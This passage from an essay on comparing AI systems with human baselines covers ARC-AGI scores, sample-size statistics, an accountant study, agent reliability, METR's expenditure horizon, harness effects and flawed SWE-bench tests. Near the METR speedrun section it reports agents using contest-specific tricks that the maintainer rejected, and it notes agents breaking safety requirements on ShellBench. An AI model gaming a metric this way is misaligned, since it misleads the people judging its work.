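Martínez could recompute the percentile because bar examiners publish means, pass rates and some score distributions. AI researchers usually have data only on the few people they tested. Wei and colleagues drew on research about measurement and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, then used it to review their 115 cases. Romero and colleagues list some of the faults that the review documented: small or convenience samples, people and models answering different questions, and no reporting of uncertainty. For a claim about most humans, a convenience sample is probably the worst of these, because testing more people from the same narrow group, such as graduate students, doesn't make the sample more representative.

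Romero and colleagues try to correct for the sample afterwards. They start with test questions that already have a measured human success rate. Many come from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for younger pupils. Others come from ICAR, a reasoning test. Its main sample had nearly 97,000 people with a mean age of 26, and about three-quarters of them were in the United States.

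For each question, a language model receives a description of the people tested, the question, the share who got it right, and a list of factors to consider, such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. It then estimates the share of the world population that would get the question right. For example, 19% of the pupils tested solved a PISA question that gives a formula linking a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace and asks how fast he walks. The model has to estimate how likely a random person in the world would be to solve it in 2025.

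The researchers convert the estimated share $p$ into a difficulty level:

$$L = -\log_B(p).$$

With a base $B$ of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The walking question would be at level 0.7 if people worldwide did as well as the pupils, and at level 1.3 if only 5% of people could solve it.

The base can differ from 10. A language model also rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales of ability and knowledge, and the researchers look for the base that best fits the estimated success rates on each scale. They get about 32 for "volume", which is roughly the length of the task, and 1.6 for comprehension. If these estimates are right, one person in 33,000 could do a level-3 task on the volume scale, and one in four could do a level-3 task on the comprehension scale. Once the scales are calibrated,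 the ratings alone could provide a rough human standard for a benchmark that no person has taken.

Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers tested models on a smaller extrapolation. They gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and had them estimate the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 when the subgroup's rate was used as the estimate. On PISA, the average error was 9 to 11 points.

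On TIMSS, the models' error was 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 from reusing one country's rate. Only two of the five models had a smaller error than this baseline, and all five were worse than it at ranking the questions by difficulty. The researchers seem to have averaged the two sets of figures differently, so small gaps mean little. The check is also easier than the real task, because the subgroup is part of the total that the model has to estimate.

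The world success rate is a model's estimate, and different models give very different estimates. On a set of TIMSS questions, the estimated world rates differed from the pupils' actual rates by an average of 9 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and 43 to 45 points for the other four. DeepSeek's estimates must therefore be at least 34 points away from the others' on average, and no measured world rate exists to show which are closer to the truth.

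The models' estimates may also be worst for people outside English-speaking countries, who make up most of the world's population. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real results for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia.

Romero and colleagues reply in part that the choice of reference population, like the choice of the metre as a unit, matters little as long as everyone uses the same one, and that researchers can then place any group of people on the scale. This defense is reasonable for comparing benchmarks with one another. It doesn't help much with a claim to have beaten most humans, because that claim depends on where the median human falls.

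### "Solved by humans" on ARC-AGI-2

A "human score" may not describe any actual person, even when hundreds of ordinary people take the test. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI contests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

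In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, mostly in San Diego. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Every puzzle in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two people, so the ARC Prize Foundation can say that humans solve 100% of them. The average test-taker scored only 60%, according to Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2*.

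The 100% is a result of how the researchers selected the puzzles, since they dropped those that too few people solved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says that about nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average. If each of ten people solves a puzzle with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least two succeed is

$$1-(1-q)^{10}-10q(1-q)^9.$$

For $q = 0.3$ this is about 85%, so a puzzle that 70% of people fail would usually still count as solvable by humans.

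The rule is suited to showing that the puzzles are not broken or impossible, and it gives people two attempts, as AI systems get. But it sets a standard that few individuals could meet. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% individually on the first version of the benchmark, and 100% combined. The gap between individual and combined scores is wider for less exceptional people. In *H-ARC* (2024), about ten online participants tried each puzzle of that version, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. The average participant solved 76% of the training puzzles and 64% of the public evaluation puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

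ARC-AGI-2 has more than one human average. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the puzzles they attempted, including puzzles that the researchers later dropped. They also give 66% and 75%, which appear to be the averages by attempt and by puzzle for the puzzles they kept. A system that scored 70% would be above the first two averages, below the third, and far below the 100% given for "humans". The contest's grand prize requires 85%, which matches none of these figures.

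None of these averages shows what the median person would score. Participants made about 26 attempts per session on randomly assigned puzzles, so probably nobody attempted all 120 puzzles in an evaluation set. Looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, so someone who then skipped it because it looked hard is counted as having failed it.

According to the LessWrong post, the testers were neither randomly selected nor otherwise representative. Chollet and colleagues did find no clear relationship between testers' scores and their occupation, programming skill or experience with puzzles, which is some reason to think a different group would have scored similarly. But everyone in the study had volunteered for an hour and a half of puzzles, and people who wouldn't volunteer for that may differ in ways the survey didn't cover.

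ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of game-like environments. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level used to be the second-best player and is now the median player. Together with a change to the maximum score per level, this raised the scores of both people and AI systems by about half a percentage point. The median is much closer to what "most humans" means, but it comes from a panel of around ten members of the public, which ARC Prize calls small and uncontrolled.

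## How many people and tasks a valid comparison needs

Whether ten people are enough for a human baseline depends on how far ahead the AI is and on what "surpassed most humans" means. It could mean that the AI beats the average human score, that it outscores more than half of the people, or that it wins more than half of its matchups, each against one person on one task. The same scores can support one of these claims and contradict another.

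### Three ways to be ahead

Suppose five people take a test and score 40, 45, 50, 95 and 95, and an AI scores 60. The AI has outscored three of the five, but the two highest scores raise the human average to 65, so the AI is below average. A few very low scores have the opposite effect. If the five people score 10, 10, 70, 70 and 70, their average is 46, and an AI that scores 60 beats the average but loses to most of the people.

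Counting pairings can give yet another answer. Here three people and an AI each do three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 65 | 65 | 10 | 46.7 |
| Ben | 65 | 65 | 10 | 46.7 |
| Cara | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| AI | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The AI beats the human average of 52.8 and outscores two of the three people. But it wins only two of the nine pairings, the ones where Ann and Ben fail task 3. A client who needs only task 1 would do better with any of the three people than with the AI.

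The reverse is also possible. If each person scored 55, 55 and 100, the AI would win two-thirds of the pairings but outscore nobody overall, because everyone would average 70.

An AI's percentile is the share of people it outscores. The average human score is easier to estimate from a handful of people, which may be why researchers so often report it. The win-or-tie rate in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, is the share of pairings in which a model's work beats or ties a professional's, so a rate above 50% doesn't show that the model outscores most professionals.

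### Beating everyone in the room

Suppose that an AI outscores a share $p$ of some population, and that researchers draw $n$ people from it at random. The chance that the AI beats all of them is $p^n$. If it does beat all of them, very low values of $p$ become implausible. The usual 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean sweep would have had only a 5% chance:

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

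| People tested, all beaten | Lower bound on the share of the population beaten |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 12 | 78% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

With four people the bound is 47%, so five is the smallest group for which beating everyone supports "better than most" at this level of confidence. Supporting "better than 99% of people" requires 299 people and no losses.

The number of people needed rises quickly as the AI loses to more of them. An AI that is only as good as the median person would beat nine or more of twelve people about 7% of the time, and ten or more about 2% of the time. So with twelve people, the AI has to beat at least ten to show, at the usual 5% level, that it is better than the median person.

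A study needs far more people to detect a narrow lead than a wide one. If the AI truly outscores 75% of the population, the study needs about two dozen people to have an 80% chance of showing that the AI outscores more than half. It needs about 150 if the AI truly outscores 60%.

All of these figures are for people drawn at random from the population in the claim, and few human baselines come close to that. They also treat each person's score as an exact measure of ability, though every score contains some error.

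### What bad luck does to a percentile

A person's score on one occasion is partly luck. People misread a question, have a bad day, or get a topic they happen to know well. This luck mostly cancels out in an average over many people, but not in a percentile, because it spreads the scores out and puts some people who are worse than the AI above it.

Suppose that people's true abilities follow a normal curve and that an AI is half a standard deviation above the mean. It is then better than 69% of people. Now suppose that luck adds as much variance to the scores as real differences in ability do. The scores spread out by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the AI's lead shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.35 standard deviations, and it appears to beat only 64% of people. In general, if the AI leads by $d$ standard deviations and the variance due to luck is $v$ times the variance in ability, the apparent share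 is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve below $x$.

Noise in the test always pulls the share of people an AI appears to beat towards 50%. An AI half a standard deviation below the mean beats 31% of people but appears to beat 36%, while one two standard deviations above the mean beats 98% but appears to beat 92%.

Giving each person more tasks reduces the effect of luck on their score, but testing more people doesn't, because each new score is just as noisy. If luck is independent from task to task, the variance it adds to a person's average score is inversely proportional to the number of tasks. If luck contributes four times as much variance as ability on a single task, an AI that is better than 69% of people will appear to beat 59% of them when each person does one task, 64% with four tasks and 67% with sixteen.

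This AI would win the same share, 59%, of single-task pairings if its own scores never varied. So an AI's win rate over pairings can be much closer to 50% than its percentile is, even when nobody's scores are as lopsided as Ann's and Ben's.

### Two people per task

Published human baselines for agents are uncommon and tend to be very small. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, notes that benchmarks of this kind rarely include comparisons with anything other than AI. Its baseline is two people per task, who could use an AI coding assistant. The agent trailed the better of the two on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either.

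Two people are too few to show how the agent ranks among people in general. If it beat both, the lower bound on the share of people it beats would be 22%. If it lost to both, the upper bound would be 78%.

*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. At least two of its 24 experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline for that task. The better of two randomly chosen experts is, on average, at about the 67th percentile of experts. Over several tasks, the baseline is harder to beat than a 67th-percentile expert because it combines the best work of different people. If one expert scores 90 and 50 on two tasks and the other scores 50 and 90, the baseline is 90 on both. An AI that scores 80 on both tasks has a higher average than either expert, who each average 70, but is below the baseline on both tasks.

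Other researchers skip the human baseline. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, argues that a human pass rate would depend on the modelers' experience, their time limit and whether anyone reviews their work first, and that none of these has a standard setting. It also argues that a reliable baseline would need several qualified people per task, which is expensive. The cost objection is hard to answer. The first objection seems weaker, since researchers can choose reasonable conditions and report them, and readers learn more from a pass rate under stated conditions than from no pass rate at all.

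Given the cost, researchers have to choose between testing more people on each task and testing more tasks. Suppose that $k$ different people attempt each of $m$ tasks. The AI's lead over people varies from task to task with standard deviation $\tau$, and people's scores on the same task vary with standard deviation $\sigma$. If researchers run the AI often enough to know its score on each task, the variance of its estimated average lead is

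$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mk}.$$

The number of human attempts is $mk$, so a fixed budget of attempts fixes the second term, and only adding tasks can reduce the first. With 48 attempts, $\tau = 25$ points and $\sigma = 30$ points, testing 12 people on each of four tasks gives a standard error of about 13 points, while testing two people on each of 24 tasks gives less than 7.

Having two people do each task can be a good way to estimate how far an AI is ahead on average, but it is a poor way to estimate the AI's percentile. Showing that an AI is "better than most people" requires a percentile, which means testing many people who each do enough tasks to have a meaningful score. That makes such a study expensive.

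The choice of tasks can also decide the result. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), AI agents completed eight kinds of audit workpaper, the documents in which auditors record their checks. On average, the agents' work passed a strict check 95% of the time for one kind of workpaper and 4% for another. The average pass rate was 68% for the four kinds they did best and 20% for the other four. If professionals passed 45% of the time on every kind, the agents would appear far better than professionals in a study of the first four and far worse in a study of the other four.

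### Twelve accountants, four month-ends

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study of exactly this size. Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells data for training and testing AI, hired twelve licensed accountants. They averaged about five and a half years of experience, although the report calls them "junior". They worked on four month-end closes, the routine in which accountants check and complete a company's books for the month. For each close, they had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

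Accountants working without AI averaged about 37% accuracy, with individual scores ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes.

Opus 5 outscored every accountant, so it also beat the average and won every pairing. All three meanings of "surpassed" therefore lead to the same conclusion here. For earlier models, the three meanings probably led to different conclusions. OpenAI's o3 passed the 37% average in spring 2025, but scores were so spread out that the median accountant's score could have been well above or below that. GPT-5 later reached about 69%, still below the best human work.

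If the twelve accountants were a random sample, beating all twelve would show that Opus 5 beats at least 78% of such accountants on these tasks. But the comparison may rest on fewer people, because Mercor designed the study to measure how much AI helps accountants, and switched to comparing unassisted people with AI when the models scored perfectly on their own. Twelve people doing four tasks each make 48 attempts, but Barton's summary doesn't give the number done without AI. If half of the accountants had used AI throughout, only six would remain, and the bound would fall to 61%. If everyone had used it on two of the four tasks, all twelve would remain, but each person's unassisted score would come from just two tasks.

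The bound stays above half either way. Mercor recruited the accountants rather than drawing them at random, but the gap between 37% and 100% is large enough that a different dozen would probably have lost too. This is fairly good evidence that Opus 5 is better than most accountants like these on these four tasks under these conditions.

Having only four tasks limits the conclusion much more. The formula used for people also applies to tasks. If an AI wins on all of four randomly drawn tasks, the lower bound on the share of tasks it would win is 47%, so the study would not show that Opus 5 wins on most month-end closes, let alone on most accounting work. Hiring another hundred accountants would improve the estimate of the model's percentile on the same four tasks, and running the model 200 times instead of 20 would show more precisely how reliable it is on them, but neither would add information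 about any other task.

The tasks were also not a random sample. They are simplified versions of tasks that Mercor designed for its own benchmark to make AI models fail. According to Barton, the tasks came to include realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that compound, so one overlooked number can produce a very low score. This design doesn't necessarily favor people, because it targeted the models of the time, and people also miss details hidden in a large set of files. Unlike people, newer models have become very good at finding such details.

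The scoring enlarges the gap. If an accountant misreads one source number in a table of ten figures, each calculated from the one before it, every figure from that line on is wrong, even if the accountant makes no other mistake. When the error is equally likely to fall on any line, 45% of the table is correct on average, although a supervisor checking each step would find nine good steps out of ten. Accountants who scored 37% could therefore have done most of the work correctly. The strict scoring isn't unreasonable, because the supervisor would still have to send the table back. But the gap between 37% and 100% is weak evidence of how much more accounting the model knows.

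Mercor's cost comparison has the same weakness. Accountants cost $10.35 per grading criterion met, and Opus 5 cost $0.21, or 49 times less. If more lenient scoring had doubled the number of criteria the accountants met, the model would still have been about 25 times cheaper, so the scoring affects this finding much less than it affects the accuracy gap.

The task writers expected a junior accountant to score about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%. The participants had five and a half years of experience on average. They did slightly better than expected if they count as junior, but much worse if they count as mid-level.

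A score based on only a few tasks could depend heavily on which tasks are selected. The full *APEX-Accounting* benchmark (2026) has 100 tasks and scores models by the criteria they meet over three attempts. More than 40 accountants with a median of 11 years' experience wrote and solved the tasks, according to Mercor (2026). Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 71.5%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with a margin of 4.8 points either way. This margin reflects the choice of tasks and shrinks with the square root of their number, so four tasks drawn at random from the benchmark would have a margin about five times as wide, or roughly 24 points.

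The simplified tasks may also leave out what is hardest for models. Barton writes that these tasks tested attention to detail, searching through files and following instructions closely. When Mercor sorted models' failures on the full benchmark, most were failures of reasoning, including 19 of 24 for Claude Fable 5 and 21 of 28 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mercor gives no human scores for the full tasks, so the accountants might have done even worse on those.

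Mercor has a commercial interest in the result. The Information has reported that the company's fast growth relies on the biggest AI companies, whose models it was testing. Barton concludes that benchmarks should move on to tasks that were formerly impossible or too expensive, and mentions that some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build. Mercor's business is recruiting those experts. The company also publishes less flattering results. TechInformed quotes its launch post for an earlier benchmark, which said "no model is ready to replace a professional end-to-end". But low scores also help a company that sells training data, so Mercor's interest doesn't clearly bias the results in one direction.

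Barton also acknowledges the main limits, including that the accountants had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from earlier months. An independent group could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty by giving accountants a few dozen ordinary month-end closes that nobody had selected for difficulty.

### Right three times out of three

Opus 5 repeatedly got the same four tasks right. Most agents are less consistent, and an average score doesn't show this. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest averages 50%, and so does an agent that succeeds half of the time on every task. If a task counts only when all three runs succeed, the first agent still scores 50% but the second scores 12.5%. A person who reliably does 40% of the tasks would score below both agents on a single run, but above the second agent when all three runs have to succeed.

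Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of score on everyday tasks in *ShellBench*. They grouped more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants by topic and had developers build 100 tasks from the common topics. In one task, the agent has to use a folder of 180 files, including an out-of-date listing, to pick a restaurant that four friends can all reach, afford and eat at. They ran 12 models in up to five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task in each setup, for 53,100 runs in total.

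OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Average of all set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempts that succeeded | 62.5% | 44.4% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 75.1% | 61.2% |
| Success on all three attempts | 48.8% | 28.2% |

If Astra had the same independent 62.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would succeed on all three attempts 24% of the time and fail all three 5% of the time. In fact, it succeeded every time on about half of the tasks and never on a quarter, so its failures are concentrated on particular tasks. On the remaining 26%, its results varied between attempts, and it succeeded about half of the time.

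That pattern is better for users than steady unreliability would be, since they can learn which requests to avoid.

Requiring a system to succeed three times out of three can change which system is ahead. Meta's Muse Wonder Full succeeded on 47.4% of single attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 on 47.0%, but Opus 5.5 succeeded all three times in 29.4% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Muse Wonder Full. These differences are too small to establish that either model is better. Even 53,100 runs leave a lot of uncertainty when they cover only 100 tasks. For example, the share of runs that broke a safety requirement was 11.1 percentage points higher for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon than for Astra, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 16.1 points. The three leading models' success rates are within 1.1 points of each other, so a different 100 tasks could easily reorder them.

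Part of the inconsistency comes from the grading. An AI judge scored 90 of the 100 tasks, and a run succeeded only if it met every criterion. When Koc and colleagues had the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail, so an agent could look unreliable even if it submitted identical work three times. If those 40 submissions are typical, inconsistent grading could account for a fair part of Astra's 26%.

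The all-or-nothing rule also counts some fairly minor faults as failures. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 152 succeeded, and 331 failed only on naming the files the agent had used. The request asked for those files, so the fault is real, but it didn't affect the choice of restaurant. Without the criteria about naming sources and handling out-of-date information, Astra's success rate rises from 62.5% to 74.7%.

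Inconsistent judging can't fully explain why an agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers, scored by a script that always gives the same result for the same final state of the machine. The best set-up solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four tries and 58.6% all four times. So the outcome varied on about 27% of tasks, and the agent or its environment must have caused that variation.

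The choice of which of these scores to compare with people's depends on how people take the test. If each person gets one attempt, the fair comparison is the AI's success rate on single attempts. Counting a task as solved when any of three attempts succeeds gives the AI two extra tries and assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. The score for three successes out of three is relevant to a user who leaves an agent to work alone, but it is unfair to the AI unless people also have to succeed three times.

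Koc and colleagues compare models only with one another, so ShellBench does not show whether 48.8% is better or worse than most people would do. That score may not be as low as it sounds, because a person with an independent 80% chance of success at each attempt would succeed three times in a row only 51% of the time.

Human reliability is hard to measure by repeating a task because people remember the answer. Someone who has already found the right restaurant in a folder won't need to search for it again, while an agent can start each run with no memory of the last. Giving the task once to each of three people doesn't solve this, because it mixes one person's inconsistency with the differences between people. Researchers could instead write several versions of each task, with the same structure but different files and answers, and give them all to both the agent and the people. This would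 also show whether the agent had learned how to do the task or had only succeeded on one version of it.

A perfect record shows high reliability only after many runs. The bound for people beaten also applies to runs. If Opus 5's 20 perfect runs on the accounting tasks are typical of its work on them, the lower bound on its success rate there is 86%, so it could still fail one time in seven. If those runs were spread evenly across the tasks, each task had five, which gives a lower bound of only 55% for any single task. To show that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, researchers would need 299 runs without a failure.

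## Giving people and systems equal conditions

Neither more people nor more runs can correct for unequal conditions. If an agent can search the web and the people it competes with cannot, testing 299 people instead of 12 only measures an unfair contest more precisely. At least eight conditions can tilt a comparison:

| Condition | A common mismatch | Side it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | People can ask what the task means, while the agent gets one written prompt | People |
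| Tools | The agent can run code, while people have no scratch paper | Agent |
| Time | People have a deadline and the agent doesn't | Agent |
| Money | The agent's bill is many times a participant's pay | Agent |
| Attempts | The agent's best run counts, while people try once | Agent |
| Practice | Developers tune the agent on similar tasks, while people see the format for the first time | Agent |
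| Motivation | People earn the same however well they do | Agent |
| Prior exposure | The agent's training data included the answers | Agent |

Any of these conditions can also disadvantage the agent. For example, an agent whose harness deletes its reasoning after every step has a handicap that no healthy person has.

Researchers call the effort to get the best performance out of a system "elicitation", and human participants need it too. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, researchers who include a human baseline should report at least how much time participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, they must also explain how they motivated participants and how long participants actually spent on a typical question.

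### Two hours, a hundred dollars or one ordinary job

Suppose a translator takes two hours to translate a news story and charges $100, while an agent takes four minutes and costs $2. If both get two hours, the agent can make 30 attempts. If both get $100, it can make 50. If both work as they normally would, each produces one translation. All three comparisons are fair, but the agent could lose the third and still win the first two if it can identify its best attempt.

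A newspaper with a deadline should compare people and systems given equal time, and a publisher with a fixed budget should compare them at equal cost. A client who will order one translation and print it should compare them under normal working conditions.

METR (2026) describes comparisons between agents and humans with two curves, $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$, which give the agent's and the human's scores after spending $x$ in time or money. Researchers can compare the scores at equal spending, or the spending needed for an equal score. The exact budget hardly matters if both curves level off early, but a single pair of scores can be very misleading if they keep rising. METR recommends telling both the agent and the human their budget and how the work will be scored, because people plan a week's work differently from a day's. It also recommends counting all costs, including the cost of running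 experiments.

METR's RE-Bench, a 2024 test of AI agents against human experts on AI research problems, is an early example of how the time allowed can change which group does better. Agents scored higher than experts when time was short and lower when it was long, so the length of the test would have determined which group appeared better. METR (2026) cites this result in a proposal for measuring where the two groups' curves of performance against time cross.

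An agent can be ahead of a person on a small budget and fall behind on a larger one, even if it is run again. METR's explanation is that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. It finds those quickly, and a second run mostly finds the same ones. If an agent gains ten points in its first hour and nothing afterwards, while a person gains two points every hour, the person overtakes the agent after five hours.

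### $2,500 for one percent

METR calls the crossing point the "expenditure horizon". It is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a person with the same money:

$$x^* = \sup\{x \geq 0 : s_A(x) \geq s_H(x)\}.$$

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

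To estimate what this progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They spent 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, which works out to about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion. The model's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1% but were too low on the six records with human estimates, so METR multiplied them by 1.58. This gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

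Six AI models then worked alone from record 78, set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for model fees and computing. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but METR reran their solutions and found that the gains were noise, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the best result, a speed-up of about 1.5%.

These horizons depend heavily on the human cost estimate. If people pay $c$ for each 1% and an agent has gained $g(x)$ percent after spending $x$, the curves cross where

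$$x^* = c\,g(x^*).$$

METR recalculated the horizons of its two best models with other values of $c$:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR argues that the speed-up at the crossing point should change much less than the horizon. This is true between the two higher cost assumptions, where dividing each horizon by $c$ gives speed-ups for Opus 4.8 of 1.32% and 1.44%. But at $1,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8 falls behind after a speed-up of only 0.12%, and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of it. The argument holds only once the agent has found most of the speed-up it will find.

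The true human cost is probably higher than $2,500, which would make the agents look better. The 95% interval for METR's correction factor is 1.07 to 2.62, so on that basis alone the cost could be anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of thinking and chatting about ideas over the year, which METR left out. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the six records took. Elsewhere, however, METR mentions only several days of such thinking, which would make little difference. Many records also used ideas from published research that other people had spent time on.

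METR counted computing costs for the agents, where they made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, but not for the people. This omission favors the people only slightly. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for 25 records between them, or roughly $280 per record, compared with about $3,600 per record for labor.

The bigger problem for a claim about most humans is that the human curve includes only people who set records, and ten of those 38 contributors achieved 90% of the total speed-up. Most programmers would presumably achieve no speed-up if they spent $3,000 worth of their time on this problem, so a horizon of $0 doesn't show that an agent is worse than most of them.

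Some of the agents' gains were also of poor quality. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected tricks that were tuned too closely to this contest, such as freezing part of the network just before the target. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the horizons describe models that their makers had already replaced.

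If an agent is ahead at every budget, the curves never cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value. This may have been true of Opus 5 on Mercor's four accounting tasks, where it got a perfect score and was far cheaper than people. In such cases, researchers can compare the cost of reaching the same score. Redwood Research capped AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost in METR's data on tasks of different lengths, and found that the trend towards AI completing longer tasks barely slowed. Budgets seem to matter most for open-ended problems such as the speedrun, where more work can always improve the result.

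### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much a harness can matter. For each level that a player completes, the score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap, where $a$ is the player's number of actions and $h$ is the number taken by the median person who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

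ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness on the same games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of losing the early parts.

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, far more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

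OpenAI had complained about the older set-up in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness preserved the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI argued that a test should use the settings customers get, which amounts to comparing under normal working conditions. ARC Prize wants a minimal harness that is the same for every company's models, but it now reports scores from both set-ups.

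Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's score as 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared this with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so Astra's score was about eight times as high on the same harness, rather than the thirteen times those reports implied.

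The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. A person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, but under the Standard harness, a model loses its earlier reasoning unless it writes a note. However, the human testers had no scratch pad, so they couldn't keep an exact written record.

The choice of harness may matter less for judging whether AI beats most people than for ranking models. OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% comes from a private set that is harder for both people and AI, so Astra probably outscored the average tester in both harnesses. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it also needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96% of levels. That median excludes people who gave up, so it is a harder standard than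 the median tester.

Two other conditions, incentives and cost, were less equal. ARC Prize paid people for finishing games, so their pay gave them no reason to save actions, although the 90-minute session gave them a reason to hurry. The models were not told how they would be scored either. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Ten people tried each game, for at most $178 in total pay, and at least two of them finished it. By this measure, hiring ten people was the cheaper way to get a game solved, partly because ARC Prize kept only games that at least two people had finished. ARC Prize also prices the electricity equivalent of a brain at 0.067 cents a game, but people can't be hired at that rate.

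Some harnesses supply strategy as well as memory. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a version of one game without a harness, and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying other games in the set. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The people who wrote the harness deserve part of the credit for the 97.1%. The human testers received no briefing on strategy, so a fair comparison would match the model using this harness with a human player who has a coach.

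### A function name that nobody mentioned

Prior exposure is harder to correct than a harness, because researchers can't remove what a model learned in training. METR first ran its speedrun agents from a record set in 2024, and Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". METR discarded those runs and started from a March 2026 record instead. The later start solved the exposure problem, but some of the records by then were AI-generated, which left fewer improvements for the agents to find.

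Exposure does the most damage when the scoring is also faulty. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the code and a description of the problem, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

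The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for more than the description specified. For example, one description covered a single bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

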